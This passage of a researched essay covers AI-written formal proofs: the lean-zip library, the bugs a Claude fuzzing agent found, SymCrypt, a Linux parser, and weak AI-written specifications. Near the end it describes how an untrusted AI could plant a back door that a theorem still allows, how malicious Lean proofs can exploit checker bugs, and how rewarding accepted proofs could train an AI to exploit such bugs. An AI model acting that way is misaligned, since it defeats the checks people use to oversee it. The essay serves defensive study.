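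According to de Moura, Claude chose the 1 GiB limit to make the proof easier, and a human engineer would probably have removed it. Compression itself does not require the limit, and a later version of the theorem, in a presentation from Lean, replaces it with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

### 105.8 million attempts to break it

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan had another Claude agent attack the library, as described in *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files by hand. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other faults, either of which a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger.

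A ZIP file contains a header that gives the size of the compressed data. The archive reader in lean-zip called Lean's runtime to read that many bytes without first checking that number against the file's size. If the header listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the runtime ran out of memory and the program crashed.

The largest number the header can hold, 2^64 − 1, had a worse effect. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records before it reserves memory, and the sum is too big for a 64-bit number:

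> 24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then wrote the file's data past the end of them. Every version of Lean at the time had this bug, so it also affected other Lean programs that read an unchecked number of bytes.

Neither fault contradicts the theorem, which is about the compression and decompression functions. The archive reader had no theorems, and the runtime is C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. Gopinathan describes the stripped-down library as purely verified code but later acknowledges that nobody had verified the archive reader. If the archive reader had compared the stated size with the file's size, this file could not have triggered either fault.

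The post concludes that both bugs were outside the proof. Some readers objected that its title suggests Lean had accepted a false proof, and Weissenbacher (2026) made a similar objection to a summary by John Regehr, pointing out that the problems were in unverified code. They are right about the proof, but opening a hostile ZIP file runs the archive reader and the runtime as well as the verified functions, and an overflow in any of them can do the same damage.

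t0yv0 (2026) points out a more practical limit: Claude proved a Lean translation correct, but the C library is the one in use. Replacing it could be risky, because a translation may be slower or behave differently in ways that the proof does not consider.

### What people still do at Microsoft

Microsoft verifies the Rust code that its engineers write for SymCrypt, so it does not have to replace working code with a translation. The Aeneas tool translates the Rust code into Lean. For example, a Rust function that changes an array in place becomes a Lean function that takes one array and returns another. Rust's rules prevent other code from changing the array at the same time, so most questions about shared memory do not arise in the translation.

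The table follows Microsoft Research's description of the work.

| Part | Who or what produces it | How it is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Rust code | Software engineers | Proof in Lean |
| Specification | Engineers, with help from AI agents | People compare it with the standard and run official test data |
| Main theorem statements | Verification engineers | People review them |
| Proofs and smaller theorems | Mostly AI agents | Lean's kernel |
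| Lean version of the Rust code | Aeneas | Users have to trust the translation |
| Models of special processor instructions | Engineers | Review, or tests against the hardware's documentation |

The agents work only on the Lean side, so they cannot change the Rust code to make a proof easier. The proofs also cover the code that chooses between versions for different processors. HACL*'s users mostly left that code unverified. For each theorem, Microsoft generates a web page that lists the theorem's preconditions and the models it relies on, so a programmer who doesn't know Lean can notice that a theorem is too weak or that a precondition is wrong.

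The first release has complete proofs for ML-KEM and SHA-3. The verified code runs in Insider builds of Windows, which are test versions for volunteers. Microsoft plans to add AES-GCM, ML-DSA and other algorithms. The proofs establish memory safety and correct results. The code is also designed to have secret independence, but Microsoft Research does not list that among the proved properties. The rest of Windows, including the programs that call SymCrypt, remains unverified.

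### Replacing part of a Linux driver

Rust's restrictions on memory make this kind of translation practical, but older C code doesn't have them. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes an attempt to rewrite some of that code first, specifically the Linux code that reads a webcam's description of its video formats. This code makes one pass over the description to count the entries and reserve memory, and a second pass to store them. In a bug fixed in 2024, the second pass could store entries that the first had not counted, and attackers had used this to help unlock phones.

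The team copied the parser out of the kernel, rewrote it in safe Rust with AI help, and ran both versions on the same inputs. After they corrected one mistake, 54,019 runs showed no differences. They then used Aeneas to translate the Rust into Lean and proved that the first pass never counts too few entries. Their first version of this theorem was false because a counter could overflow, and an AI prover found a counterexample.

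The team has not yet proved that the parser never panics on a valid description. A panic is a controlled stop, which is safer than an overflow, but inside a kernel it can still bring down the whole machine. The new parser is in a trial repository, and Klaus does not report that Linux has adopted it.

The comparison also led the team to a bug in both versions. The driver multiplies the bits per pixel by the width and height of a video frame, then divides by 8 to get the frame's size in bytes. If a malicious camera reports 32 bits per pixel and a frame of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels, the product is exactly 2^32. That wraps to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the driver records a size of 0 instead of 512 MiB. Later checks prevent a memory error, but a size of 0 can make the driver fail. A proof that the Rust behaves exactly like the C would have guaranteed that the new parser had this bug too.

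### Cheaper proofs and cheaper attacks

*We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) illustrates how much cheaper proofs have become. ImperialViolet wrote a decoder for the Zstandard compression format and wanted to prove four facts about its tables, including that every table entry leads to a valid one. Several AI models could prove them in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to change the code to make it easier to prove, and the decoder was ten times slower than the standard one. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which AI agents chose what to specify in three existing codebases and proved over 1,200 theorems with almost no human work. The agents also found bugs in a drone autopilot.

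When proofs take less work, developers can verify more of a system, but when attacks also take less work, the code left unverified becomes more dangerous. Suppose a system has 100 exploitable bugs spread evenly through its code. If proofs eliminate the bugs in 10% of the code and attackers can find one in ten of the remaining bugs, they find 9. If proofs later cover 60% of the code but attackers can find half of the remaining bugs, they find 20, so the system is less secure even though much more of it is verified.

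But defenders can use the same tools. If they find and fix 30 of those 40 remaining bugs first, attackers find only 5. Lean's developers had a fix for the runtime overflow under review soon after Gopinathan reported it. Products that rarely receive updates will benefit less.

The verified part of a system also grows unevenly. AI models can turn the public standards for ciphers and compression formats into specifications, but it is harder to specify how a driver should handle a faulty camera. Code that is hard to specify may stay unverified for longer, even though some of it handles data from attackers.

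### Specifications that accept wrong answers

If AI also writes the specification, a successful proof may establish very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny. On 164 small programming problems with ten attempts each, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked only basics such as whether the program finishes. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

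These figures are better evidence about the acceptance rate as a measure than about what AI models can do, because the example in the original method's prompt had no postcondition either. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that required each program to refer to a specification, but 11% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15% on another. A postcondition can also be too weak. For example, the postcondition for a program that should return the largest number in a list might require only that the result is not negative. The program could then return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still be verified.

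AI models can also copy a program's mistake into its specification. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the first. A proof should fail, but it succeeds with either of these postconditions:

- The result is one of the two numbers. (This is true but too weak.)
- The result equals the first number. (This describes the bug.)

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 1,403 C programs, 903 of them wrong, along with the requirements in English. The models sometimes made both kinds of mistake, and more elaborate prompts did not eliminate them. An engineer who asks AI to specify existing code, such as the Linux parser, faces the same risk.

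*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, and the best wrote specifications that passed the tests for only 46 of 164 problems. The newest of the six dates from late 2025, so current models probably do better. The score also depended on whether a model could prove that its specification accepted correct examples, so some good specifications may have failed.

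A weak specification causes problems for code that calls the component, because the caller can rely only on what the specification guarantees. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) tested specifications that AI agents had written for 52 textbook algorithms. For each algorithm, the agents wrote a small program that called it, then tried to prove, using only the specification's guarantees, that the program always gave the expected answer.

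One test stored a key in an empty hash table with three slots, then looked it up. The proof failed because the specification allowed the table to reject every new key, even when it had space. Another algorithm should connect the points in a network with the lowest total edge weight, but its specification accepted wrong answers. In all, the specifications of eight algorithms had gaps, which the agents fixed with some guidance. Swamy and Lahiri warn that small tests like these can miss gaps in the other 44.

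### Installing a proof from an untrusted AI

Some AI safety proposals depend on proofs because people may not be able to trust the AI that writes the code. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems supply their code with proofs that much simpler programs could check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes using a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification in that model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that such proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough for strong guarantees about the most serious threats.

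That objection is weaker for ordinary software, whose code the proof tools can read exactly. According to Lean's presentation, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is working with Signal and Lean's developers on Signal Shot, a project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code. Even if the project succeeds, that code will run on phones with unverified operating systems. An attacker who controls the phone could read messages after Signal decrypts them.

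De Moura is more optimistic about joining components, and argues that if each has a proof against a shared specification, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction". That regulator opened a discussion on Lobsters, a forum for programmers, where a commenter replied that two correct components can still interact in a way that violates a property of the whole system. De Moura's claim holds if the shared specification includes that property and the components' contracts fit together, but it does not cover adjacent unverified code, such as lean-zip's archive reader.

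An untrusted author makes gaps in a specification more dangerous. lean-zip's main theorem would allow a decompressor that handles one special file differently, as long as the compressor never produces that file. Nothing suggests that lean-zip contains such a back door, but an AI could plant one and the theorem would still hold.

Checking the proof can also be risky because Lean files can run programs while Lean processes them. A malicious proof could alter other files on the computer or the Lean installation itself. Lean's developers recommend checking suspicious proofs with Comparator, which runs the untrusted code in a sandbox and passes on only the finished proof.

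This was not enough to stop a bug in Lean's kernel that came to light in July 2026. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that Ramana Kumar used AI to help produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the bug could make the kernel accept any statement, even with Comparator. Listing a theorem's axioms, which exposed the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, does not reveal a mistake in the kernel. A separate checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a different bug in nanoda. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

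Monniaux and Boulmé argued that a faulty proof checker is unlikely to do much harm by accident. That argument is weaker when developers train an AI by rewarding proofs the checker accepts, because the training could also reward exploiting the checker's bugs. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two formal methods specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will fool experienced Lean users. Max wins if, within a year, such a proof passes Comparator and the experienced users who examine it need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Thomas expects more bugs in Lean, but thinks its users can inspect a proof in enough ways to find the flaw sooner. Both support using formal methods for AI safety and want developers to strengthen the tools first.
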